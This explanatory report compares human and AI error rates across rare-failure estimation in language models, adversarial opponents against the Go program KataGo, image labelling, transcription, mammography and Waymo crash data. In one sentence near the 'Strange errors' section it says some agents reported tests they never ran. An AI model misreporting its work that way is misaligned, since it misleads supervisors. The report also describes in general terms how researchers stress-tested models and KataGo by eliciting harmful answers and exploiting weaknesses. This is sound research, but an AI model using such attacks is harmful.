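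Developers could also train a model to lower its estimated probability of failure. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, because both rely on examples of the failure. Training against an estimate from activation extrapolation might reduce failures that no search has found. Latent adversarial training, a variant of adversarial training, alters a model's internal activity directly, so it doesn't require an input that has the same effect.

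Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison and found that importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had corrected for this with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't know. Parulekar and Liu instead used a scoring rule that can handle zeros. They also added a method that breaks a rare event into stages and, at each stage, generates new artificial records from the ones that got furthest. If one record in ten passes each stage, nine stages correspond to a probability of one in a billion.

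When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new method beat all the earlier ones on two of the three models and tied with the older extrapolation method on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, the older extrapolation method did better than the new one because the older method tended to overestimate. A developer checking for catastrophic failures might prefer it for that reason. The ranking is least certain for the rarest tokens, since a one-in-a-billion event would have come up only about four times in the 4.3 billion texts used to calculate the true values.

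All of these results concern single tokens from models with one to four layers. Parulekar and Liu describe work by Angell and colleagues (2026) on complete answers. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make it less safe, collect harmful answers, and reweight them to estimate how often the original model would give harmful answers. This takes far fewer samples than sampling the original model until it gives harmful answers, but it estimates the risk from only one query, not from everything users might ask.

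### Go programs and opponents trained to beat them

The best programs for the board game Go are far stronger than any person. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes such superhuman play from perfect play, which requires an optimal move in every legal position. A superhuman program can therefore still play badly in some positions.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for these positions by training opponents against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They kept KataGo fixed while each opponent learned from playing it, and the opponent could run KataGo's neural network to predict its replies. The first opponent won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent had more points.

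The researchers blocked this trick with a simple rule and trained another opponent. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo set to examine 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Training the opponent took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The opponent gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the ring. For most of the game KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture.

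More computing time reduces the weakness but doesn't remove it. The opponent still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. Yet the opponent loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without computer help. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since used the ring against several other leading programs.

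KataGo's developers started adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The original opponent soon lost nearly every game, but after further training it won 47% of games against an updated KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. In one, KataGo and an opponent trained against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers built a program around a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of network.

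New opponents defeated all three defences. When the programs examined 65,536 positions per move, the opponents won 56% of games against KataGo's May 2024 network, 42% against the program from the nine rounds and 78% against the transformer. All of them used variations on the ring. The researchers also found a different trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then prevent it from recapturing. This worked in 91% of games at 512 positions per move, but less well when KataGo examined more positions.

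The defences did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, another new opponent won 81% of games when the defender examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the research, reports a similar result for KataGo's December 2023 network. One opponent's win rate fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo examined 16 times as many positions. A program nearly always beats a fixed opponent it has trained against, but the difficulty is finding enough different attacks to train on. In the nine rounds, training the opponents took 18 times as much computing as training the defender.

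Tseng and colleagues suggested speeding up the search for attacks, or training each program against a varied population of opponents instead of copies of itself. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that population training in a two-player setting generally made the trained players harder to exploit, but a newly trained opponent still beat every one of them more than half the time. Changing the network has also helped somewhat. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a network with both kinds of layer that handled ring positions better than the type KataGo uses.

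The win rates from 2024 may not hold for current versions of KataGo, and a recent human victory doesn't show whether they do. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one, as 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had a two-stone head start worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. Shin won the second game by protecting that lead, not by using the ring.

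A month later, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said in a livestream that people can beat the best programs by deliberately playing like a fool, even after giving them a nine-stone head start. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) quotes the remark, but he didn't offer a new test.

### Missed targets and misleading images

People also do worse on rare inputs. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures roughly like X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one picture in ten did, and 30% when one in 100 did. Misses became more common because people who seldom found anything were more willing to answer that nothing was there, not because the tools were harder to see. This makes them different from ordinary lapses of attention.

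Professionals show the effect too. In a 2013 study by Wolfe and colleagues, 125 newly trained American airport screeners searched simulated bags as part of their final assessment. They missed a larger share of threats when at most 5% of the bags contained one than when threats were common. After a session with many threats and immediate feedback, they performed better when threats became rare again.

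Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found in the same year that radiologists missed more cancers when cancer was rare. Over nine months, they slipped 50 cases of breast cancer into a hospital's normal screening work, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of them. When six radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, they missed 12%. A test with many targets can therefore greatly underestimate the share of targets a professional will miss at work.

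Part of the difference is a trade-off, since people who expect targets also raise more false alarms. Redwood's filter made the same trade-off, rejecting harmless snippets to catch more injuries. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that most of the extra misses in a simple search disappeared when people could correct their last answer. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe later found that this didn't prevent many of the misses in a harder search that resembled luggage screening.

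Tests with altered images are a closer parallel to the attacks on AI systems. Small changes to the pixels of a photograph can make an image classifier mistake a cat for a dog. In 2018 Elsayed and colleagues made such changes and showed the pictures to people for less than a tenth of a second. People chose the wrong one of two labels more often than with control pictures that had changes of the same size. With unlimited time, they could still recognise what the pictures showed.

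Veerabadran and colleagues found in 2023 that image changes designed to fool a classifier can also influence people who aren't in a hurry. They showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the version altered to make a classifier label it a cat more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than two steps on a 256-step scale. But a slight preference when forced to choose is much less serious than mistaking the picture for a cat.

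In 2020, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan searched more directly for human errors. They trained a neural network to imitate people's choices in simple games, trained an AI adversary against the imitation, and tested the adversary on real people. In one game with two options, the adversary steered people towards its target option about 70% of the time. In another game, people had to press a key for one symbol but not for the other, and the adversary arranged the symbols so that people made almost 25% more mistakes.

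These effects are small compared with losing 97% of games, but researchers have searched for weaknesses in people far less thoroughly than in KataGo. An opponent can play a frozen copy of KataGo as many times as the opponent's trainers have the computing power for, and the copy never learns from its losses. Nobody can copy a Go champion, erase the champion's memory after every game, or run the champion's brain on millions of chosen positions. People may have serious weaknesses that nobody has found, though they seem to learn more from each one that is exposed. According to Tseng and colleagues, novices can easily learn to defend against the ring, while KataGo still lost to new variations after training on many examples.

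## People and machines measured on the same task

Error rates can show whether people or machines are more reliable only when both do the same task. Researchers have given both the same photographs, recordings or X-rays and scored their answers against one key. The results still depend on who the people were, how much time they had and how they had to answer.

### What a fair comparison needs

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from linguistics between *competence*, which is what a person or system knows, and *performance*, which is what it does when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they didn't expect them to fall, but they stare longer at an object that floats in the air than at one resting on a surface, which suggests that they do expect unsupported objects to fall. They may drop toys only because they have poor control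 of their hands. Other differences remain after researchers remove such obstacles. Chimpanzees have the wrong vocal tract for speaking English, so psychologists taught a chimpanzee sign language instead. It learned some signs but never the grammar, which suggests that its vocal tract wasn't the only obstacle to learning a language.

Test design can also put machines at a disadvantage. Some image classifiers label a pattern of bars and swirls "crossword puzzle" with high confidence, but they have to choose from a fixed list and can't answer "some vertical bars". Zhou and Firestone found that people choosing from the same kind of list agreed with the classifiers more often than chance. In another experiment, people recognised objects from small patches of a photograph until the patches shrank below a critical size, when their accuracy fell sharply, while classifiers' accuracy declined gradually.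 This difference depended on how the patches were selected. The researchers had selected them by testing people, and on patches selected by testing classifiers, the classifiers' accuracy fell just as sharply.

Some differences don't disappear like this. Nine networks of an older type stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same, a task people find trivial. Firestone found no unfairness in the test that would explain the result.

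A comparison of error rates at full effort needs the same inputs, time, tools and scoring for people and machines, and the people must be skilled, rested and motivated. A hospital choosing between radiologists and a machine may instead want the radiologists' error rate in their usual working conditions, even if they are tired and in a hurry.

The human score also depends on who takes the test. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, recommend trying the test on a few people first, recruiting enough participants, reporting how much they vary, and excluding the research team from the sample. They complain that reports of machines beating people at language tasks often omit how many people took the test or how they were recruited. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities,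 asks developers to state both, along with the participants' qualifications and the resources they could use. It also asks developers who give no human score to explain why.

### How much the test conditions change human scores

Few published scores meet these standards. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 101 reports that introduced tests in which AI models answer questions about images. Of these, 52 gave no human score, and another 28 gave one without saying how many people it was based on. Only one mentioned a time limit for the people, and only one gave the screen resolution.

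Kang and colleagues then measured how much such details matter. They took 960 questions from ten of these tests and reduced each to two possible answers, so guessing would give a 50% error rate. In the main online study, 100 people answered under four conditions.

| How long people saw the image | When they first saw the question | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | After the image | 33.1% |
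| 80 milliseconds | Before the image | 31.3% |
| As long as they wanted | After the image | 24.2% |
| As long as they wanted | Before the image | 19.0% |

Of 20 AI models, 13 beat people who glimpsed the image without knowing the question, but only six beat people who read the question first and took their time. Seven models were therefore better or worse than people depending on the viewing conditions, and a developer could truthfully report either result. The best model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, had an error rate of 6.5% and beat people in every condition.

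People can get error rates below even the 19%. On V\*, a test of finding small details in large pictures, people got 39% of questions wrong under the best conditions, but the test's creators had reported a human error rate of about 1%. The two results used different samples of questions and different answer formats, but the people who got 39% wrong also saw each picture at a fixed size and couldn't zoom in. Kang and colleagues recommend letting people zoom when a test depends on detail.

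### Labelling photographs

The longest-running comparison uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, such as computer mice and breeds of dog. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports the first careful human test. Two people labelled photographs at about one a minute, with 13 example pictures for each category. An answer counted as right if any of five guesses matched the label. One person practised on 100 images and got 12.0% wrong. The other practised on 500 and got 5.1% wrong, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet, that year's best program.

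Some of the gap between the two people may reflect talent rather than practice. But almost half of the less practised person's errors came from failing to notice that the right category was on the list, and such errors become rarer with experience. Of the more practised person's 76 errors, 18 were of this kind and 28 came from confusing similar animals. James Reason would call most of these errors knowledge-based mistakes.

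A year later, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a program with an error rate of 4.94%, the first published claim to beat the human score of 5.1%. The paper noted that this did not make machine vision better than human vision in general. Even on ImageNet, the result was weak evidence that the program beat people, since the human score came from one person and 1,500 images. Sampling error alone makes that person's true error rate uncertain by about one percentage point in either direction.

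Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, trained people much more thoroughly. Five labellers practised with immediate feedback, wrote a 400-page guide to the categories, and consulted a dog show judge about difficult cases. They then labelled 2,000 images over 28 days, half from ImageNet and half from a newer collection made in the same way. They made one guess per image, but any correct label counted, because a photograph of a desk may also show a screen and a mug.

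| Test | Human error rate | Machine error rate |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet in 2014, five guesses | 12.0% and 5.1% | 6.8% |
| ImageNet in 2020, one guess, any correct label | 2.7% to 8.1% | 4.5% (best model) |
| Newer photographs in 2020, scored the same way | 3.3% to 8.9% | 10.4% (best model) |

On 1,000 ImageNet images, the error rates of the best labeller and the best model were too close to separate clearly. On the newer photographs, every person's error rate stayed about the same, while the model's more than doubled. People were also far better than the model at labelling inanimate objects. The best labeller got less than 1% of these wrong in both collections, while the best model got about 5% wrong on ImageNet and 11% on the newer photographs.

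All five labellers were authors of the paper, a practice Cowley and colleagues advise against, and they helped decide which labels counted as correct. Three had seen the test images during earlier work, at least six months before. The best score came from one of the two who hadn't, so memory doesn't explain it. But authors may be the only people willing to learn 1,000 categories for an experiment, so this is about as close to full effort as a labelling test has come.

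The programs kept improving after 2020. The best models in *When does dough become a bagel?* had an error rate of 3% or less on a version of ImageNet that accepts several labels. Nearly half of the supposed errors were correct answers, and about 40% were obviously wrong to human reviewers. Removing the correct answers puts the real error rate near 1.5%, which is lower than the best labeller's 2.7%, but the two figures come from different answer keys.

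In 2026 seven trained annotators relabelled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and a third of the images showed objects from several categories. On the new labels, EVA-02, a program trained specially for ImageNet, had an error rate of 8.6%, and the general-purpose model GPT-5.4 had an error rate of 22.4%. These rates can't be compared with the human error rates from 2020, because the new labels count different answers as correct.

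The obstacle that Firestone described also affects general-purpose models, since they have to fit their answers into ImageNet's categories. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) found that the model LLaVA-OneVision had an error rate of 47% when it had to name a category from the list and any other wording counted as wrong. The rate fell to 29% when the model could describe the object freely and a program matched the description to the nearest category.

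Human labels are no longer clearly better than a model's as an answer key. When GPT-4o, an older model, disagreed with trained annotators, Kisel and colleagues had the annotators look again without knowing which answer came from the model. In about half of the cases where the annotators had given a single label, they switched to the model's answer or added it to their own.

### Transcribing telephone calls

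Researchers have disagreed about the human error rate in speech recognition. The error rate is the number of wrong, missing or added words in a transcript, divided by the number of words spoken. In 2016 Microsoft had professionals transcribe two sets of recorded telephone calls, with a second person listening again to correct the first person's transcript. Their error rate was 5.9% on Switchboard (calls between strangers) and 11.3% on CallHome (mostly calls between relatives and friends). Microsoft's program had error rates of 5.8% and 11.0%, and the company announced that it had matched human performance.

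IBM repeated the human test in 2017 with three professionals and had a fourth person check their work. After checking, the best transcriber's error rates were 5.1% on Switchboard and 6.8% on CallHome. IBM's program had error rates of 5.5% and 10.3%, lower than those of Microsoft's transcribers on both sets but higher than those of IBM's best transcriber. The extra check lowered each transcriber's error rate on Switchboard by about half a percentage point or less, so much of the difference between the two companies' human results on CallHome must come from the choice of people or their instructions. Picking the best of three transcribers after seeing the scores also makes human performance look slightly better than it is.

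Microsoft's program reached an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard later in 2017. By 2021, IBM researchers thought programs had practically reached the limit of what the test could measure. Part of the remaining error comes from mumbled words and disagreements over how to write down hesitations, so lower error rates on these recordings would be weak evidence about whether people or programs recognize speech better.

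### Reading mammograms

A medical trial can count what happens to patients after the reading, so it depends less on one expert's answer key. The largest randomised trial of AI in breast cancer screening is MASAI, in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's final results for almost 106,000 women. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, an AI program sent each mammogram to one or two radiologists based on its assessment of the risk, and marked suspicious areas for them.

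The trial's main outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next screening or within two years of the last one. *Sensitivity* is the share of all known cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found.

| Outcome | AI with radiologists | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers missed (100% minus sensitivity) | 19.5% | 26.2% |
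| False alarms among women without cancer | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The drop in interval cancers could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial met its goal of showing that AI support was no more than 20% worse. The difference in the share of cancers missed was statistically significant. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

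Most of the increase in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, comes from cancers that apparently would not have caused symptoms within two years. The published rates imply that screening found about 340 cancers in the AI group and 260 in the control group, and that about 82 and 93 interval cancers appeared later. So screening with AI support found about 80 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer appeared between screenings. That drop in interval cancers alone would have raised sensitivity only to about 76%. Finding the additional cancers early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and two years of follow-up is too short to tell which. More encouragingly, the AI group had 75 invasive interval cancers against 89 in the control group, and 38 larger or more advanced ones against 48.

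At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so it doesn't measure the error rate of AI alone. A 2023 Swedish study by Dembrower and colleagues comes closer to doing so. Two radiologists and an AI program each read the mammograms of about 55,600 women, and radiologists then discussed every case any of the three had flagged. The AI's flags led to 246 cancer diagnoses, the two radiologists' flags to 250, and the flags of one radiologist and the AI together to 261. The program was therefore about as good as two radiologists at picking out suspicious cases, but people still decided which women to call back.

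In each group of the MASAI trial, screening missed a cancer in only about one in 600 women screened, but the missed cancers made up one in four or five of all cancers in the group. A person or program could therefore be called "99.8% reliable" at screening simply because cancer is rare.

### Whether people and machines fail on the same cases

Two performers with the same error rate may fail on the same cases or on entirely different ones. Vision researchers measure the overlap by *error consistency*. They count how often two performers agree, meaning that both are right or both are wrong, and compare this with the agreement that their accuracies alone would produce:

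error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A value of 0 means the errors overlap no more than chance would predict, and 1 means the two always fail together. One example is the 2014 ImageNet test, which has counts for the more practised person and GoogLeNet on 1,500 images.

| | GoogLeNet right | GoogLeNet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 1,352 | 72 |
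| Person wrong | 46 | 30 |

The two agreed on 1,382 images, or 92.1%. The person was right 94.9% of the time and GoogLeNet 93.2%, so independent errors would give an agreement of

0.949 × 0.932 + 0.051 × 0.068 ≈ 0.888

and the error consistency is

(0.921 − 0.888) / (1 − 0.888) ≈ 0.30

The person and the program both failed on 30 images. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared only about five, so the overlap is larger than this figure may suggest. About five of the 30 shared failures could come from wrong labels, and others from photographs so crowded with objects that the label was close to arbitrary. The same formula gives 0.23 for the two people on the 204 images they both labelled. That value is based on only five shared errors, but it is no evidence that the people's errors were more like each other's than like the program's.

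Larger studies do find that people resemble each other more than they resemble models. *LAION-C* (2025) tested models on images unlike those in their training data and found an error consistency of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and models. Kang and colleagues found a maximum of about 0.4 between a model and their participants' majority answer, compared with 0.63 between one participant and the majority of the others when people read the question first and took their time.

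*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out that the possible range of error consistency depends on how different the two accuracies are. This weakness will matter more as machines improve. If a model is right 95% of the time and people 80%, the value cannot exceed 0.35, even if people also fail on every question the model gets wrong. A falling value may therefore mean only that a model has become more accurate than people. The formula also divides by zero when neither side makes any errors.

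The kinds of error can be more informative than the overall error rate. In 2014, about a fifth of GoogLeNet's errors involved small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, and none of the person's did. In the 2026 study, by contrast, people often missed small details that the stronger models found. Three tests based on detailed or real-world scenes accounted for 76% of the questions that most people got wrong and these models got right. The models had improved, but the conditions had also changed. The 2014 labeller could spend minutes on an image, and the 2026 participants couldn't enlarge theirs, so neither result shows a fixed difference between human and machine vision.

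### Strange errors

Many people think machines make errors no person would make. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that this difference in kind matters more than how often machines err. People tend to make mistakes at the edge of what they know, and more often when they are tired. Those who are weak at calculus will often admit it. Schneier and Sanders write that a language model may be as likely to propose that cabbages eat goats as to fail at calculus, and that it sounds as confident when it is wrong as when it is right.

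Repeated tests suggest that this description is too strong, because models fail many tasks on every run and some of their errors follow a pattern. People do not always know when a task is too hard for them, as the overconfident students in Nairobi showed. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for scoring machines against an inflated idea of what people can do.

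Some of the strange errors that classifiers appear to make are really mistakes in the labels. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, examined the 1,892 ImageNet images that all 66 of a group of classifiers got wrong. Of those on which new annotators reached a clear verdict, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11% of the whole set. Only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single kind of object. A search for images that every classifier gets wrong will therefore mostly find labelling errors. Real errors tend to be particular to one model. Of 518 questions that people answered correctly in the study by Kang and colleagues, only two were answered wrongly by at least nine of the eleven strongest models.

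Human errors may also look less strange because people have had centuries to design jobs around them. Schneier and Sanders note that casinos rotate their dealers because attention fades, and that hospital staff mark the limb that needs surgery and count the instruments afterwards. Leaving a clamp inside a patient is bizarre, and it seems ordinary only because it has happened often enough for hospitals to have a routine against it.

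Strange errors don't prove that machines are less capable than people, but they do affect whether machines are safe to put into existing jobs, because a safeguard designed for one kind of error may do nothing about another. Rotating dealers to prevent fatigue, for example, doesn't help with a program that never tires. A supervisor who trusts a colleague's report that a test passed has little protection against an agent that reports a test it never ran, as some agents did in the study by Wang and colleagues. Machines also allow safeguards that people would not tolerate, such as asking the same question twenty times in different words. Replacing a person with a machine that has the same error rate may therefore cause more harm or less, depending on whether the checks around the job change as well.

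## Records of self-driving cars and other deployed systems

Driving offers the best comparison of people and machines in real use. Robotaxis work on the same streets as human drivers, federal regulators make their operators report crashes, and Americans drive more than three trillion miles a year. Only Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, publishes how far its cars have travelled with nobody at the wheel. Its rivals report crashes without mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

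### Crashes per million miles

Waymo's staff have described their method in several peer-reviewed papers. One of them, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues' *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. Its results include 85% fewer suspected serious injuries than with human drivers, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*.

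Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas, up to June 2026. For each kind of crash, it estimates how many crashes an average human driver would have had over the same distance in the same places. The counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The confidence intervals don't include uncertainty in the human rate.

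| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo crashes | Expected from human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

Waymo's cars therefore had an injury crash every 1.5 million miles, compared with one every 265,000 miles for human drivers. They had a serious crash every 90 million miles, which is about one per nine billion decisions if we use Vance's guess of 100 decisions per mile. The count of three could rise, because Waymo includes a crash in the top row only if a police report confirms the severity, and it sometimes can't get the report in time.

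The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes the institute's study of reports that self-driving companies filed from 2021 to 2024. After removing duplicates and incidents that weren't real crashes, the researchers were left with 736 crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of these to the police.

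Waymo's driverless cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Based on those 64 crashes, the 95% interval for the 68% reduction is about 60% to 76%. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's own figure.

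### What the human benchmark counts

A fair benchmark for robotaxis has to count each vehicle in a crash. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles, or 3.3 vehicles in crashes per million miles. A robotaxi company counts every crash that one of its cars is in, so its rate should be compared with the second figure. Using the first, an easy mistake to make with published crash statistics, would make a fleet of average drivers look more than 70% worse than average.

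Human drivers also fail to report around half of all crashes and a third of those with injuries, according to IIHS. Robotaxi operators had to report even a scraped undercarriage until regulators changed the rules in 2025. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. Comparing all of Waymo's reports with police records of human drivers' crashes would make its cars look far worse than they are.

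Waymo assumes that 32% of injury crashes involving human drivers are not reported to police, and it raises the human benchmark to account for them. Without this correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%, which would not change the conclusion. The 32% is a national estimate, and the true share may differ between cities. Waymo makes no such correction for serious crashes or airbag deployments, so those comparisons probably favour the human drivers slightly.

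Location makes a larger difference. Waymo uses crash and mileage records from the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. The next table compares its results for injury crashes with the IIHS results for all crashes a person would report.

| City | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction in injury crashes (Waymo) | Change in reportable crashes (IIHS) |
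|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 4% higher |

The benchmark crash rate for human drivers is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while Waymo's rate barely differs. The software may handle crowded streets nearly as well as quiet ones, or the benchmark may exaggerate how dangerous San Francisco is for an ordinary driver. The IIHS figures give some support to the second explanation, since San Francisco has the largest reduction in Waymo's comparison but one of the smallest in the IIHS study. However, the two studies count different events over different years. IIHS also notes that a minor bump can damage a robotaxi's expensive sensors, so more of its crashes meet the reporting threshold.

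The Austin result means very little because IIHS had only about 555,000 Waymo miles to examine there, according to Collision Repair Mag. Human drivers would have had about two crashes over that distance at their average rate for the four cities.

The comparison doesn't account for every driving condition. Crash rates are higher late at night, but the mileage records are yearly averages, so Waymo can't adjust for the time of day its cars drive. None of its cities in the comparison gets much snow. Its cars also sometimes travel empty, so fewer people are at risk of injury. That can't explain much of the result, because airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is just as large.

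Waymo's cars are newer than most, and newer cars have better brakes and automatic emergency systems. The insurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo to test how much this affects liability claims, using data from 25.3 million miles. According to the summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the average driver. Compared with drivers of recent models, it had 86% and 90% fewer. Newer cars must therefore have had about 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average car, so vehicle age accounts for only a small part of Waymo's advantage.

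Liability claims also reflect blame, since a successful claim normally requires that the insured driver was at least partly responsible. Crash counts include crashes regardless of fault, so both Waymo's total and the human benchmark include cars that were standing still when somebody hit them. This matters most for front-to-rear crashes, which made up 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes, against an expected 169. That is a reduction of 48%, compared with 96% at intersections, where Waymo had 15 injury crashes against an expected 404. Waymo doesn't publish who was at fault, but a plausible explanation for the smaller reduction is that its cars rarely run into the car in front but can do less about a driver approaching from behind.

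A type of crash can make up a larger share of the total while becoming rarer, so calculating a crash rate requires mileage. In the same data, front-to-rear crashes make up 48% of Waymo's injury crashes and only 17% of human drivers', although Waymo has about half as many of them per mile. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that file reports, which doesn't require mileage but can't show how often their cars crash.

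Human agents sometimes help Waymo's cars remotely by answering questions about confusing scenes, so even these rates don't belong to the software alone.

### Deaths

Waymo does not yet compare deaths separately, because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result. At the latest national rate of 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would average only 2.8 deaths over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Even if Waymo had no deaths over that distance, it would be slightly short of the 294 million miles that Kalra and Paddock's method requires.

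In January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. Waymo's software could hardly have prevented the death, but a benchmark that ignores fault has to count it. With one death, the upper bound on Waymo's rate is about 1.7 per 100 million miles, well above the national rate for human drivers. The national rate also covers rural roads and freeways, so a proper comparison needs local rates for city streets.

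The fall in serious crashes is good evidence that deaths have fallen too, since the same kinds of collisions can cause serious injuries or deaths. If deaths fell in proportion, the reduction would be about 95%. But three serious crashes are too few to show whether the software's worst crashes are as likely to kill as those of human drivers. The data are consistent with a large reduction in deaths but don't rule out a smaller one, or none.

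### A driver who always pays attention

All of these benchmarks describe the average driver, so they can't show how the software compares with a person at full effort. Police often record whether a driver in a crash was drunk, but nobody knows how many miles people drive drunk or sober, so we can't calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers.

The Virginia Tech recordings suggest that a rested, sober and careful driver could be much better than average. Inattention came just before nearly 80% of the crashes. If attentive drivers had avoided all of these, they would have crashed about a fifth as often, which is close to Waymo's rate for injury crashes. This estimate is optimistic, because some of the crashes would have happened anyway, and most were minor ones that police never recorded. Still, such a driver might match much of Waymo's improvement over the average driver.

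Waymo's researchers simulated 72 fatal crashes that happened in Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix, between 2008 and 2017, replacing a human driver in each with the Waymo software. In some simulations the software replaced the *initiator*, whose action started the conflict, for example by running a red light. In 39 others it replaced the *responder*, who had to react. It avoided every crash as initiator and 82% as responder.

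The first result is weak evidence of skill, because a program that obeys speed limits and traffic lights will avoid most of the crashes that began with a person speeding or running a light, as would a law-abiding human. The responder's role is a better test of skill, but the original responders may also have been tired or distracted.

In 2022 John Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo therefore added a second comparison, with a model of a driver who is not impaired and has both eyes on the conflict, which Waymo abbreviates to *NIEON*. Johan Engström and colleagues, also at Waymo, had based the model's reaction times on recordings of real crashes and near-crashes. They proposed that people start reacting to a visible hazard only after noticing that another road user isn't doing what they expected, for example that a car isn't slowing down for a stop sign. The modeled driver starts to react as evidence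 against what the driver expected builds up, and reacts faster when the surprise is sudden. The modeled driver then brakes or steers as an attentive person would.

The attentive-driver model avoided 62.5% of a set of the Chandler crashes when placed in the responder's role, and the Waymo software avoided 75%. The model reduced the risk of serious injury by 84% and the software by 93%. The software had two thirds as many collisions as the model, a much smaller advantage than in the crash records, where it has had less than a fifth as many injury crashes as the average driver. The two ratios measure different things, but their contrast suggests that much of the software's advantage on the road comes from never being drunk, tired or distracted.

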